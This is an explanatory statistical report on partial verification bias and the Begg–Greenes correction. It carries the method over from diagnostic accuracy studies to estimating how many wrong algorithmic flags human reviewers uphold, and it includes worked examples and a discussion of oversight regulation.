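# Partial Verification Bias: Using Methods from Diagnostic Medicine to Estimate What Human Reviewers of Algorithmic Flags Miss

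## How checking mainly the positives distorts a test's measured accuracy

Partial verification bias is an error in a test's measured accuracy. It arises when investigators establish the truth about only some of the people they tested, the test results influence which ones, and the analysis ignores this. Typically, patients who test positive get a confirmatory test, but most patients who test negative do not. Any cases of disease that the test missed in these unchecked patients go uncounted, so the test looks better at finding disease than it is.

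Doctors and statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and their work is relevant to a newer one, human review of algorithmic flags. Many organisations use an algorithm to flag suspect cases, such as benefit claims or payments, and a person to review each flag. Someone usually checks the reviewer's decisions to reject flags but not the decisions to let them stand. Flags that the reviewer wrongly let stand therefore go uncounted, much as missed cases of disease do.

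### The two-by-two table

A study of diagnostic accuracy applies two procedures to the same patients. The index test is the one being evaluated. The reference standard is the best available method of finding out whether a patient has the disease, such as a biopsy. Verification means applying the reference standard to a patient. If each procedure has two possible outcomes, every patient falls into one of the four cells of a two-by-two table.

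Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. According to Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, Yerushalmy introduced both terms in 1947. Predictive values run in the opposite direction, from the test result to the truth. The positive predictive value is the share of people testing positive who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of people testing negative who don't. Correcting the bias depends on this difference in direction.

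### A study of 1,000 people

Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, gives a hypothetical study in which 1,000 people take a screening test and 10% of them have the disease. The test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. If everyone gets the reference standard, the results are these:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Test negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |

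Now suppose that the investigators verify everyone who tests positive but only 10% of those who test negative:

| | Disease, verified | No disease, verified | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 90 | 0 | 170 |
| Test negative | 2 | 81 | 747 | 830 |

(The 2 and the 81 are what one would expect on average. In a real study chance would move them about.)

An analyst who drops the 747 unverified people and works from the rest gets a complete-case estimate. Here it gives a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, and a specificity of 81/171, or 47%. Selective checking distorts both figures. It removes 18 of the 20 missed cases from the sensitivity calculation but none of the 80 detected ones, and 729 of the 810 correct negatives from the specificity calculation but none of the 90 false alarms.

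Odds make the size of the error easier to predict. In the full table the test catches 4 cases for every one it misses (80 to 20). Among verified patients it appears to catch 40 for every one it misses (80 to 2). The figure has gone up tenfold because people who test positive are ten times as likely to get the reference standard. In general, let $v_1$ be the share of test-positives who get the reference standard and $v_0$ the share of test-negatives who do, and suppose that nothing except the test result affects who gets it. Then, apart from chance,

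$$\frac{\text{apparent sensitivity}}{1-\text{apparent sensitivity}}=\frac{v_1}{v_0}\times\frac{\text{true sensitivity}}{1-\text{true sensitivity}}$$

For specificity, the same ratio $v_1/v_0$ divides the odds instead of multiplying them. The true odds of 9 to 1 (810 to 90) become 0.9 to 1, which gives the 47% specificity above.

The distortion therefore depends more on the imbalance in checking than on the amount of it. Verifying 20% of the positives and 2% of the negatives would give the same sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 47%, only less precisely. If the investigators verified all the positives and half the negatives, they would get 89% and 82%. If they verified no negatives, they would get a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero for practically any test. If they checked negatives more often than positives, sensitivity would look too low and specificity too high.

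De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe much the same factors in words: how selective the reason for not verifying patients is, how many patients go unverified, and the ratio of positives to negatives among them. They recommend correction even when few patients lack a reference result, because those few can still be very unusual.

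The diagnostic odds ratio, a common single-number summary of accuracy, is the product of the two odds. It is 36 both in Alonzo's full table (4 × 9) and among the verified patients (40 × 0.9). Anyone who compares studies by that number alone could therefore miss a bias that has moved sensitivity by 18 percentage points.

### Why the predictive values survive

Of the 170 people who test positive in the example, 80 have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 47%. Partial verification does not change this value, because all 170 get the reference standard. The negative predictive value is 98% both among all 830 negatives (810/830) and among the 83 whom the investigators verified (81/83).

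This is because each predictive value is calculated from only one row of the table. The verified negatives are a representative tenth of all the negatives, so the proportion with disease is right even though their number is too small. Sensitivity and specificity are distorted because they combine both rows, and a smaller share of the negatives was verified than of the positives.

The bias can be corrected because everyone took the test, so the investigators know how many people got each result. From the verified patients, they also know how common the disease is among people with each result. They can then rebuild the original table by scaling each row back to its full size, which is the idea behind the correction Begg and Greenes published in 1983.

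The idea has two limits. If nobody verifies any negatives, there is no proportion to scale up, and the number of missed cases could be anything from none to all 830. The idea also depends on why patients are verified. De Groot and colleagues point out that the predictive values stay unbiased when verification depends on the index test result alone. If doctors also consider other information about the patient, the verified patients in a row no longer represent the rest of the row, and the predictive values become biased too.

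### Why medicine leaves the negatives unchecked

Verification is incomplete mostly because of the order in which doctors test patients, not because of carelessness. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) describes how diagnosis normally starts with cheap, harmless tests and moves on to costly, burdensome or risky ones only for patients who still look ill. The reference standard tends to come near the end of that sequence.

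Sometimes verification is physically impossible. When surgeons use a PET scan to look for distant spread of oesophageal cancer, a pathologist can examine tissue from any hotspots, but if there are none, nobody knows where to take a sample. Verification can also be unethical. De Groot and colleagues give the example of angiography for a blood clot in the lung, an invasive procedure that doctors now consider unethical in patients at low risk because it can cause serious complications. A study's protocol can also limit who is verified. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Study, which Alonzo cites, recommended a biopsy only for men with a level of prostate specific antigen (PSA, a protein in the blood) above 4.0 ng/ml or an abnormal rectal examination.

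Patients and doctors also sometimes decline the confirming test. In another prostate study, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for a biopsy, but 54 of those 145 never had one, for unrecorded reasons.

### How large the error is in real studies

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes an extreme case. A study of 1,366 children used the surgeon's view of the appendix as its reference standard, so it included only children who had surgery, and children without pain in the lower right of the abdomen rarely do. The study reported that this pain was 96% sensitive and 5% specific for appendicitis, which would make it useless as a diagnostic sign because 95% of the children without appendicitis also had it. Kohn and colleagues interpret the study as really measuring how close the pain is to being a requirement for surgery.

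Very high sensitivity and implausibly low specificity appear together again in the heart-scan data that Arifin and Yusof (2022) use in their tutorial, *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Of 2,688 patients who had the scan, 471 went on to coronary angiography, and only 44 of those 471 had a negative scan. The complete-case sensitivity is 97.5% and the specificity is 14.4%.

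Investigators studying stool tests for hidden blood often send only the people who test positive to colonoscopy. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* reports a meta-analysis in which the pooled sensitivity for colorectal cancer was 0.70 in studies with verification bias and 0.36 in studies without it. At the lower figure, the test misses nearly two in three cancers. Pooled specificity was 0.88 in the biased studies and 0.96 in the others. These are different studies of different people, so the gap may not all be due to verification, but the figures differ in the way the odds formula predicts. In the biased studies, the odds for sensitivity are about four times as high, and the odds for specificity are about a third as high.

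The problem persists in *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing* (Contento-Anaya, Contento-Anaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of 160 hospital patients who had a stool test. Of those with a positive result, 71% had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those with a negative result. A Begg–Greenes correction lowered the test's sensitivity for abnormal colonoscopy findings from 95% to 78% and raised its specificity from 17% to 53%. Only 39 patients had a colonoscopy, so the corrected values are rough, but both changed in the expected direction.

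### From work-up bias to verification bias

Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a test's value may look falsely high unless doctors interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently of each other. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which both met early optimism and then disillusionment. Alonzo credits their article with the idea of "work-up bias", in which a positive result triggers the diagnostic work-up, and the work-up determines who enters the study.

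Begg and Greenes named the problem "verification bias" in *Biometrics* in 1983 and supplied a correction based on Bayes' rule. Other writers call it "referral bias" or "ascertainment bias." The term "partial verification bias" is more exact because it distinguishes the problem from a related one described at the end of this section.

### Three reasons why a verdict may be missing

Statisticians now usually treat an unverified patient's true disease status as missing data. Whether they can correct for this depends on why the data are missing.

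When data are *missing completely at random*, the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the patient. Naaktgeboren and colleagues cite a study of rapid malaria tests in which a few blood samples were lost before anyone could look at them under a microscope. In such cases, an estimate based only on patients with complete data is less precise but not biased.

Data are *missing at random* (MAR) if, once recorded facts are taken into account, the chance of verification does not depend on the unknown truth. Despite the name, verification can be very lopsided. In a study of visual inspection for cervical cancer, only a random subset of the women with a normal inspection received the reference standard, a closer examination with biopsies. A woman's chance of verification depended on her inspection result, but among women with a normal result it did not depend on whether she had the disease.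 The data would still be MAR if the investigators had also favoured older women for verification, provided they recorded each woman's age, but a correction would then have to use age as well. The data in Alonzo's 1,000-person study are MAR in the simplest form.

Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when verification still depends on the patient's true disease status after accounting for the recorded facts. Suppose a man with chest pain has a normal stress test, but his cardiologist sends him for angiography because he looks grey and frightened, and she records neither sign. If patients who look like that more often have diseased arteries, then disease is more common among the verified negatives than the unverified ones, and the recorded data don't explain the difference. Scaling up from the verified group would then overstate the number of missed cases. Arifin and Yusof mention the same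 mechanism when clinicians withhold verification because they have already judged the patient's disease status.

An analyst can often detect that data are not missing completely at random by comparing the recorded characteristics of verified and unverified patients. But De Groot and colleagues state that the available data cannot be used to test whether the missing data are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR), because the test would require information that nobody recorded.

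### When negatives get a different reference standard

When investigators can't justify an invasive procedure for patients who test negative, they often follow those patients for a while instead and count them as healthy if the disease doesn't appear. Every patient then gets a diagnosis, but the method depends on the test result. If the two methods can give different diagnoses for the same patient, the result is differential verification bias.

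Differential verification can bias measured accuracy in a different direction from partial verification. Suppose some mild cases of appendicitis clear up untreated. A child with a mild case and the typical pain goes to surgery, the surgeon finds an inflamed appendix, and the pain counts as a correct positive. A child with an equally mild case but no such pain goes home and recovers, and the absence of pain counts as a correct negative. Because the sign is counted as correct in both children, sensitivity and specificity both rise, Kohn and colleagues explain, whereas partial verification typically raises one and lowers the other. For a disease that becomes detectable only during follow-up, both fall.

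Kohn and colleagues work through a study of 958 adults with elbow injuries, in which the index test was whether the patient could fully straighten the arm. All 647 who could not do so had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had X-rays, which showed 2 fractures. The other 253 had only clinical follow-up, which found 3 problems. If fractures were as common in those 253 as in the 58, X-rays would have shown about 6 that follow-up missed. That is a small number, but it matters because doctors hoped to rule out fractures in patients who could straighten the arm.

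The terminology varies. Contento-Anaya and colleagues use "differential verification" to mean that positives had endoscopy more often than negatives did, which this report calls partial verification. The distinction matters because an analyst can see which patients have no verdict and estimate the missing results, but when a weaker method supplies the verdict, nothing appears to be missing and any error enters the table as data.

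## Treating human review as a diagnostic test

Suppose a benefits agency uses an algorithm to flag suspect claims. An official reviews each flag and either overturns it, so the agency pays the claim, or upholds it, so the agency refuses the claim. The official's job is to catch flags that the algorithm should not have raised. Researchers can measure how well the official does this in the same way they measure how well a medical test finds disease.

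The condition to detect is that the flag is wrong, meaning that the claim has no real problem. A positive result is therefore an overturned flag. (This can be confusing, because in everyday speech the suspicious claim would be the "positive" one. But the algorithm has already tested the claim, and the reviewer is testing the flag.) The other parts match up as follows:

| Diagnostic medicine | Human review of flags |
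|---|---|
| Patient | Flagged case |
| Disease | The flag is wrong |
| Index test | The reviewer's decision |
| Positive result | Overturned flag |
| Negative result | Upheld flag |
| Reference standard | Re-examination by an expert panel |
| Missed case of disease | Wrong flag that the reviewer upheld (a miss) |
| Sensitivity | Capture rate: the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn |

Specificity is the share of right flags that reviewers uphold, and it falls below 100% when they overturn some flags by mistake.

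Researchers who study human oversight already think in similar terms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something has gone wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-by-two table. Its 2,784 participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The paper's "undercorrection" rate is the share of incorrect figures that a participant accepted, or 100% minus the capture rate.

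*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 801 untrained volunteers compared pairs of photographs. Most pairs showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm would have matched as one person. The volunteers missed 8.5% of these false matches at the loosest of three security settings and 21% at the strictest, so their capture rate fell from about 92% to 79%.

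Both teams could calculate a capture rate because they knew the truth about every case in advance. Beck and colleagues had planted the errors, and Edakoth and colleagues knew who was in each photograph. An agency reviewing real flags doesn't have this information, so it has to pay experts for every verdict, and it usually chooses which cases they examine.

### Overturned, upheld and never flagged

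An agency that uses this kind of review ends up with overturned flags, upheld flags and cases the algorithm never flagged. The capture rate concerns only the flagged cases. Calculating it requires knowing how many of the overturned flags were wrong and how many of the upheld flags were wrong.

If the algorithm doesn't flag a claim that has a real problem, the error is the algorithm's and not the reviewer's, because the reviewer was asked to check only flagged claims. An expert panel that examined a sample of unflagged claims would therefore learn about the algorithm's sensitivity but not the reviewer's.

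People can easily confuse a reviewer upholding a wrong flag with an algorithm overlooking a problem claim, because both are errors that the system missed. But they usually harm different parties. The first costs an honest claimant money, while the second leads the agency to pay out money it should have kept.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims and its algorithm flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers overturn 100 flags and uphold 900. An expert panel checks every overturned flag and finds that 80 were wrong and 20 were right. The panel also checks 30 of the upheld flags, because those claimants appealed, and finds that 10 were wrong and 20 were right.

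| | Flag wrong, verified | Flag right, verified | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Upheld | 10 | 20 | 870 | 900 |

The remaining 9,000 claims have no flag, so they don't appear in the table.

The panel has found 90 wrong flags, and reviewers overturned 80 of them. The complete-case capture rate is therefore 80/90, or 89%. An agency could publish that figure in good faith, and it would sound reassuring.

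But the panel verified all of the overturned flags and only 3.3% of the upheld ones. This thirtyfold imbalance is three times as large as the one in Alonzo's screening example. If none of the 870 unverified flags were wrong, the capture rate would be 89%, and if all of them were wrong, it would be 80/960, or 8%. So 89% is the highest value the agency's records allow, and it is correct only if every claimant with a wrongly upheld flag appealed.

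If the appealed flags were typical of all upheld flags, the capture rate would be about 21%, but there is no particular reason to think they are. Claimants who know they have done nothing wrong may be more likely to appeal, but some of them may give up or never learn that they can appeal.

### Why the usual statistics cannot reveal the capture rate

The statistic that an agency can most easily collect is the override rate, the share of all flags that reviewers overturn. In the example it is 10%. It depends on three unknown quantities. Let $p$ be the share of flags that are wrong, $c$ the capture rate, and $m$ the share of right flags that reviewers overturn by mistake. Then

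$$\text{override rate} = p\,c + (1-p)\,m$$

One equation can't determine three unknowns. Verifying every overturned flag helps a little, because it separates the two terms on the right. In the example, the agency learns that $p\,c$ is 8%. It still can't tell whether there are few wrong flags and reviewers catch most of them, or there are many and reviewers catch a small share of them.

Here are two invented review processes that could both lie behind the agency's records:

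| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overturned | 80 | 80 |
| Right flags overturned | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong flags upheld (misses) | 20 | 320 |
| Right flags upheld | 880 | 580 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Capture rate | 80% | 20% |

Reviewers catch four out of five wrong flags in process A and one out of five in process B. Both processes have the same override rate, and a panel that checked every overturned flag would find 80 wrong flags and 20 right ones in each. The processes differ only in their upheld flags, which the agency has hardly checked.

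The same ambiguity affects trends over time. Suppose the number of correct overturns fell from 80 to 40. The algorithm might be raising half as many wrong flags, or it might be raising the same number of wrong flags while reviewers catch half as many. A manager who looked only at the override rate could mistake worse review for a better algorithm.

Both changes can also happen together. In the face recognition experiment, stricter settings let fewer false matches through, but those that remained were harder for people to spot. A falling override rate would then partly reflect fewer false matches and partly reflect reviewers missing a larger share of them.

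*Agreement rates* have the same weakness. The share of flags that reviewers uphold is 100% minus the override rate, so reporting it adds no information. An agreement rate of 100% is still a useful warning, because a reviewer who upholds every flag has a capture rate of zero if any of the flags are wrong. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wanted monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because a careful reviewer will also agree nearly all the time if the algorithm is nearly always right.

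A high override rate isn't proof of good review either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point and recommends that organisations combine such metrics with qualitative reviews of cases. A reviewer could reach any override rate by overturning flags at random. Overturning one flag in ten this way would match the 10% in the example but catch only 10% of the wrong flags.

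Some organisations measure how often two reviewers agree. This shows whether decisions are consistent, but reviewers can be consistently wrong. Beck and colleagues note that agreement may overstate quality when the same AI suggestion has influenced every reviewer. If a second reviewer in process B saw the algorithm's flags and deferred to them as the first did, both would uphold the same 320 wrong flags and their agreement would look excellent.

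*Successful appeals* reveal some of the misses to the agency, but their number depends on both how many misses there are and what share of the people affected appeal. Ten successful appeals could come from process A if half of the 20 claimants with wrongly upheld flags appealed, or from process B if about 3% of the 320 did. If each process also had 20 unsuccessful appeals, both would reproduce every number in the agency's records, including the complete-case capture rate of 89%.

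*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* gives two reasons why people may not file an objection: they don't know the procedure, or they fear that objecting will count against them. If an agency made appeals easier, more of them would probably succeed even with reviewers no worse than before, and the agency would seem to have improved if it made appeals harder.

Reviewers' decisions can also mislead anyone who uses them to judge the algorithm. Reviewers uphold 90% of flags in both processes, so the algorithm seems to be right 90% of the time. That is correct for process A, but in process B the algorithm is right only 60% of the time, and the reviewers' misses make it look more accurate than it is.

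### What organisations and regulators record

Recent evidence from regulators is mostly about whether human review happens at all, which must be established before asking how many errors it catches. The ICO spoke with employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers quotes its conclusion that many of them were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy reports that many employers had described their tools as decision support, but the regulator found that there was often no meaningful human involvement.

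The ICO also describes how review quality can vary within a single hiring process. A hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. If we treat the low score as a flag, a manager who rejects every low scorer has a capture rate of zero. Reading the other applications carefully doesn't change that, because those candidates had no flag to overturn.

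These findings come from discussions with about 30 employers, so they can't show how common the problem is across the economy, and they don't include capture rates. In the impact assessment for its draft guidance on automated decisions, the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". A regulator can establish that a review was perfunctory without knowing how many errors it missed, and a review that wasn't perfunctory may still miss many.

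In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) published a checklist that EU institutions can use to assess their own human oversight. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers trained users, logs, performance indicators, appeal mechanisms, root cause analysis after failures, and the authority to override the system, among other things. These measures are sensible, but logs record what a reviewer decided, not whether the decision was right, and root cause analysis can begin only after someone notices a failure. Unless somebody also re-examines upheld flags, most misses will not show up in any of these records.

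Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that this includes being able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) and override the system. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

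*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* calls this a capability standard and argues that a regulator can't easily verify it. A capture rate would be relevant evidence, though it measures something slightly different, because a reviewer may have the authority and training to override a system and still fail to do so in most cases where they should.

### Where the analogy is loose

Human reviewers vary more than a laboratory test, which follows much the same procedure for each patient. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more incorrect figures than sceptical people did, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. An agency's capture rate is therefore an average over its staff, and it can change when people join or leave. An agency that wants to correct for partial verification should also record who reviewed each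 flag. If one reviewer misses more than the others and that reviewer's claimants also appeal more often, the appealed cases will be unrepresentative of the rest.

The rate also depends on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two digits the wrong way round, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. In the face recognition study, the share of false matches that volunteers missed varied nearly twofold across four algorithms, even though the algorithms were about equally accurate. If an agency replaces its algorithm, then, it can't assume that the old capture rate still holds. (Medical tests also perform differently in different groups of patients, so here the analogy is under strain but doesn't break.)

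Reviewers also get tired and run short of time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes, in discussing AI agents that ask people for approval, that review quality can fall when requests are too frequent or people are under time pressure. The ICO's *Human review* guidance tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. A single capture rate for the year could hide a good rate in quiet months and a poor one in busy months.

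Another difference is that the reviewer knows what the algorithm concluded. Ransohoff and Feinstein wanted doctors to interpret a test independently of the final diagnosis, but a person reviewing flags can't be independent of the algorithm, because the flag is the reason for the review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Edakoth and colleagues hid the algorithm's decisions from their volunteers, and they warn that showing such information could make reviewers less likely to spot false matches. Their capture rates of 79% to 92% may therefore be too high for workplaces where reviewers see the algorithm's decision, although they expect trained examiners to do better than their volunteers. In either case, an agency measures the performance of a person who has seen a flag,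 which may be worse than the same person's unaided judgement.

It is also not always clear what counts as a wrong flag. Whether a claimant declared an income is a question of fact, but whether a hiring algorithm has treated women unfairly may not be. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a system that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male candidates, a gap that counts as a sign of unfairness under the provider's own threshold. With ten candidates of each sex, that is a difference of one person. The overseer or a supervisor often has to decide whether the result really is unfair, and an expert panel would face the same difficulty.

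Finally, unlike blood samples, reviewers may change their behaviour because of how the agency checks them. Beck and colleagues asked some participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's figure, a small amount of extra work that accepting it didn't require. Those participants accepted more incorrect figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

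Checking only the overturned flags creates a similar imbalance, because reviewers know that a panel will look at their decision if they overturn a flag and can be fairly sure that nobody will if they uphold it. Some reviewers might plausibly uphold doubtful flags to avoid the scrutiny. If so, the agency's checking would lower the true capture rate and also make it look higher than it is. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since its participants were paid online workers with no supervisor to worry about.

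Reviewers who expect an audit of upheld flags may take more care while it lasts, which would lead the agency to overestimate the capture rate in ordinary weeks. The agency can reduce this problem by auditing decisions that reviewers made before they knew about the audit.

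## The Begg–Greenes correction

For each test result, the Begg–Greenes correction scales the counts of verified patients up to the total number of patients with that result. It then calculates sensitivity and specificity from the resulting full two-by-two table in the usual way. The arithmetic is easy to do by hand, but it is harder to judge whether the verified patients are enough like the unverified ones.

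### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Let $T=1$ mean a positive index test and $T=0$ a negative one. Let $D=1$ mean the patient has the disease, and $V=1$ that the patient received the reference standard. Sensitivity is $P(T=1\mid D=1)$, which investigators can't estimate directly from the verified patients because patients who test positive are overrepresented among them.

The first step, as Alonzo sets it out, is to turn the probability around with Bayes' rule:

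$$P(T=1\mid D=1)=\frac{P(D=1\mid T=1)\,P(T=1)}{P(D=1\mid T=1)\,P(T=1)+P(D=1\mid T=0)\,P(T=0)}$$

The numerator is the share of all patients who have the disease and test positive. The denominator adds the share who have the disease and test negative.

The second step is to find each quantity on the right. $P(T=1)$ and $P(T=0)$ are easy, because everyone took the index test. But investigators can observe $P(D=1\mid T)$, the disease rate among people with a given result, only in verified patients. The method therefore assumes that

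$$P(D=1\mid T)=P(D=1\mid T,\,V=1)$$

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the disease is as common in the verified patients as in the whole group. This is the MAR assumption when the test result is the only recorded fact that matters.

The third step replaces the probabilities with counts. Suppose $n_1$ patients test positive and that, among the verified ones, $s_1$ have the disease and $r_1$ don't. Let $n_0$, $s_0$ and $r_0$ be the same counts for patients who test negative. Then

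$$\widehat{\text{sensitivity}}=\frac{n_1\frac{s_1}{s_1+r_1}}{n_1\frac{s_1}{s_1+r_1}+n_0\frac{s_0}{s_0+r_0}}\qquad
\widehat{\text{specificity}}=\frac{n_0\frac{r_0}{s_0+r_0}}{n_0\frac{r_0}{s_0+r_0}+n_1\frac{r_1}{s_1+r_1}}$$

The last term in the first denominator, $n_0s_0/(s_0+r_0)$, is the estimated number of missed cases. Alonzo notes that these are also the maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed counts most probable.

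Naaktgeboren and colleagues describe this calculation as weighting. If investigators verified one negative in ten, each verified negative counts as ten people. The correction divides the apparent odds of sensitivity by $v_1/v_0$, which undoes the distortion shown in the earlier odds formula.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the weighted form in *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China*. They screened 5,026 school students for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, with a physical examination and an AI-assisted 3D scan of the back. All 185 students who stayed positive on rescreening had an X-ray, which confirmed scoliosis in 160. The researchers also X-rayed 300 of the 4,841 negatives, chosen at random, and found 2 more cases. Each of those 300 students represents about 16 negatives, so the 2 cases count as about 32. Weighting lowers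 the sensitivity estimate from 98.8% (160/162) to 83.2% (160/192.3). The MAR assumption is safe here because the researchers randomly selected which negatives to X-ray.

### Chest pain patients in an emergency room

In most clinical data, doctors make that decision. Alonzo works through a study by Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues in which 487 people who came to an emergency room with chest pain had stress echocardiography, an ultrasound of the heart under exertion or a drug that mimics it. Only 78 went on to coronary angiography, which shows whether an artery is significantly narrowed. Doctors verified 62.5% of the positive results and 6.9% of the negative ones.

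| | Disease, verified | No disease, verified | Unverified | Total | Disease, estimated | No disease, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 43 | 7 | 30 | 80 | 68.8 | 11.2 |
| Test negative | 15 | 13 | 379 | 407 | 218.0 | 189.0 |

Of the 50 verified positives, 43 (86%) had the disease. Applying that rate to all 80 positives gives an estimated 68.8 cases. Of the 28 verified negatives, 15 (54%) had the disease, which gives an estimated 218 cases among all 407 negatives. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 68.8/286.8, or 24.0%, compared with a complete-case estimate of 74.1% (43/58). Specificity rises from 65.0% (13/20) to 94.4%.

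The correction lowers the test's estimated sensitivity, the share of people with diseased arteries it detects, from three quarters to 24%. But the corrected table implies that more than half of the people with a normal stress test had significant coronary disease, which seems high. De Groot and colleagues describe a stress echocardiography study in which the decision to refer a patient for angiography depended on the patient's history as well as the test result. If that happened here too, the 28 verified negatives were probably sicker than the other 379, and 24% is too low. If the disease were half as common in those 379 as in the 28, sensitivity would be about 37%.

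The uncorrected figure of 74.1% is much harder to defend. It would be right only if about 9 of the 379 unverified negatives had the disease, yet 15 of the 28 verified negatives did.

### The heart-scan data and the width of the interval

The heart-scan data that Arifin and Yusof use in their tutorial contain more patients, but very few verified negatives. Of the 1,423 people with a positive scan, 427 had angiography, and 195 of them had coronary disease. Of the 1,265 with a negative scan, 44 had angiography, and 5 had the disease. The results, with 95% confidence intervals, are these:

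| | Complete-case estimate | Begg–Greenes estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97.5% (95.3 to 99.7) | 81.9% (68.1 to 93.1) |
| Specificity | 14.4% (10.2 to 18.6) | 59.2% (55.4 to 62.4) |

The correction makes the interval for sensitivity almost six times as wide. The uncorrected interval on the left is narrower, but it describes how the test performs only among people whom doctors chose to verify, and it doesn't contain the corrected value.

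The variance formula shows where the extra width comes from. Writing $\widehat{Se}$ for the corrected sensitivity,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{Se})\approx\widehat{Se}^{\,2}\,(1-\widehat{Se})^2\left[\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)+\left(\frac{1}{s_1}-\frac{1}{s_1+r_1}\right)+\left(\frac{1}{s_0}-\frac{1}{s_0+r_0}\right)\right]$$

The formula for specificity replaces $\widehat{Se}$ with the corrected specificity and each $s$ with the matching $r$. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

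The first pair of fractions in the square brackets reflects chance variation in how many people test positive, the second in the disease rate among verified positives, and the third in the disease rate among verified negatives. In the heart-scan data, the pairs come to 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.177, so nearly 98% of the uncertainty comes from the 44 verified negatives, mostly because only 5 of them had the disease. Another thousand angiograms for people with positive scans would hardly narrow the interval.

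Arifin and Yusof got the intervals for the Begg–Greenes estimates by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the estimate on random resamples of the data, in this case 999 of them. The formula gives a similar interval for sensitivity, 69.5% to 94.3%. It works less well for the Shanghai students, where the upper end is above 100% because there are only 2 missed cases. These corrections are known to be weak when there are few missed cases, and the simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* examines this problem.

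### Applying the correction to appealed flags

In the invented benefits example, the panel checked all 100 overturned flags and found 80 wrong, so only the 900 upheld flags need scaling up. Of the 30 upheld flags that claimants appealed, 10 were wrong. One third of 900 is 300, so the correction gives 300 misses and a capture rate of

$$\frac{80}{80+900\times\frac{10}{30}}=\frac{80}{380}=21\%$$

The complete-case estimate of the capture rate was 89%. With the Begg–Greenes correction, the variance formula gives an interval of roughly 12% to 30%. The correction also raises specificity from 50% (20/40) to 97% (600/620).

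These results hold only if appeals are unrelated to whether the flag was wrong. Process A from the previous section, with a true capture rate of 80%, could produce exactly the same records, yet 80% is far outside the interval. The interval accounts for chance in which 30 of the 900 upheld flags the panel saw, but it is calculated as if those 30 were a random sample. A narrow interval is therefore no evidence that they were.

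Researchers face the same difficulty when patients with negative tests get the reference standard for reasons unrelated to the test result. Nouri, Bouhalassa and colleagues (2026), in *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy*, tested a checklist for finding compression of the spinal cord in the neck on 200 people, most of whom had sought care for lower back disease. Of the 69 who screened positive, 57 had an MRI scan of the neck, and 29 of them were diagnosed with the condition. Of the 131 who screened negative, 26 had a scan for some other clinical reason, and 1 of them had the condition. The correction lowers sensitivity from 96.7% to 87.4% and raises specificity from 47.2% to 78.8%.

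Nouri and colleagues argue that the 26 scanned negatives probably had more symptoms than the rest, which would make 87.4% a conservative lower bound. An agency could make a similar argument about its 21% if it had reason to think that claimants with wrong flags appeal more often than others. But this argument addresses only one source of error. As Nouri and colleagues acknowledge, the corrected figure in the spinal study depends on a single missed case. Its interval runs from 67% to 100%, and a second missed case among the 26 would have lowered the estimate to 78%.

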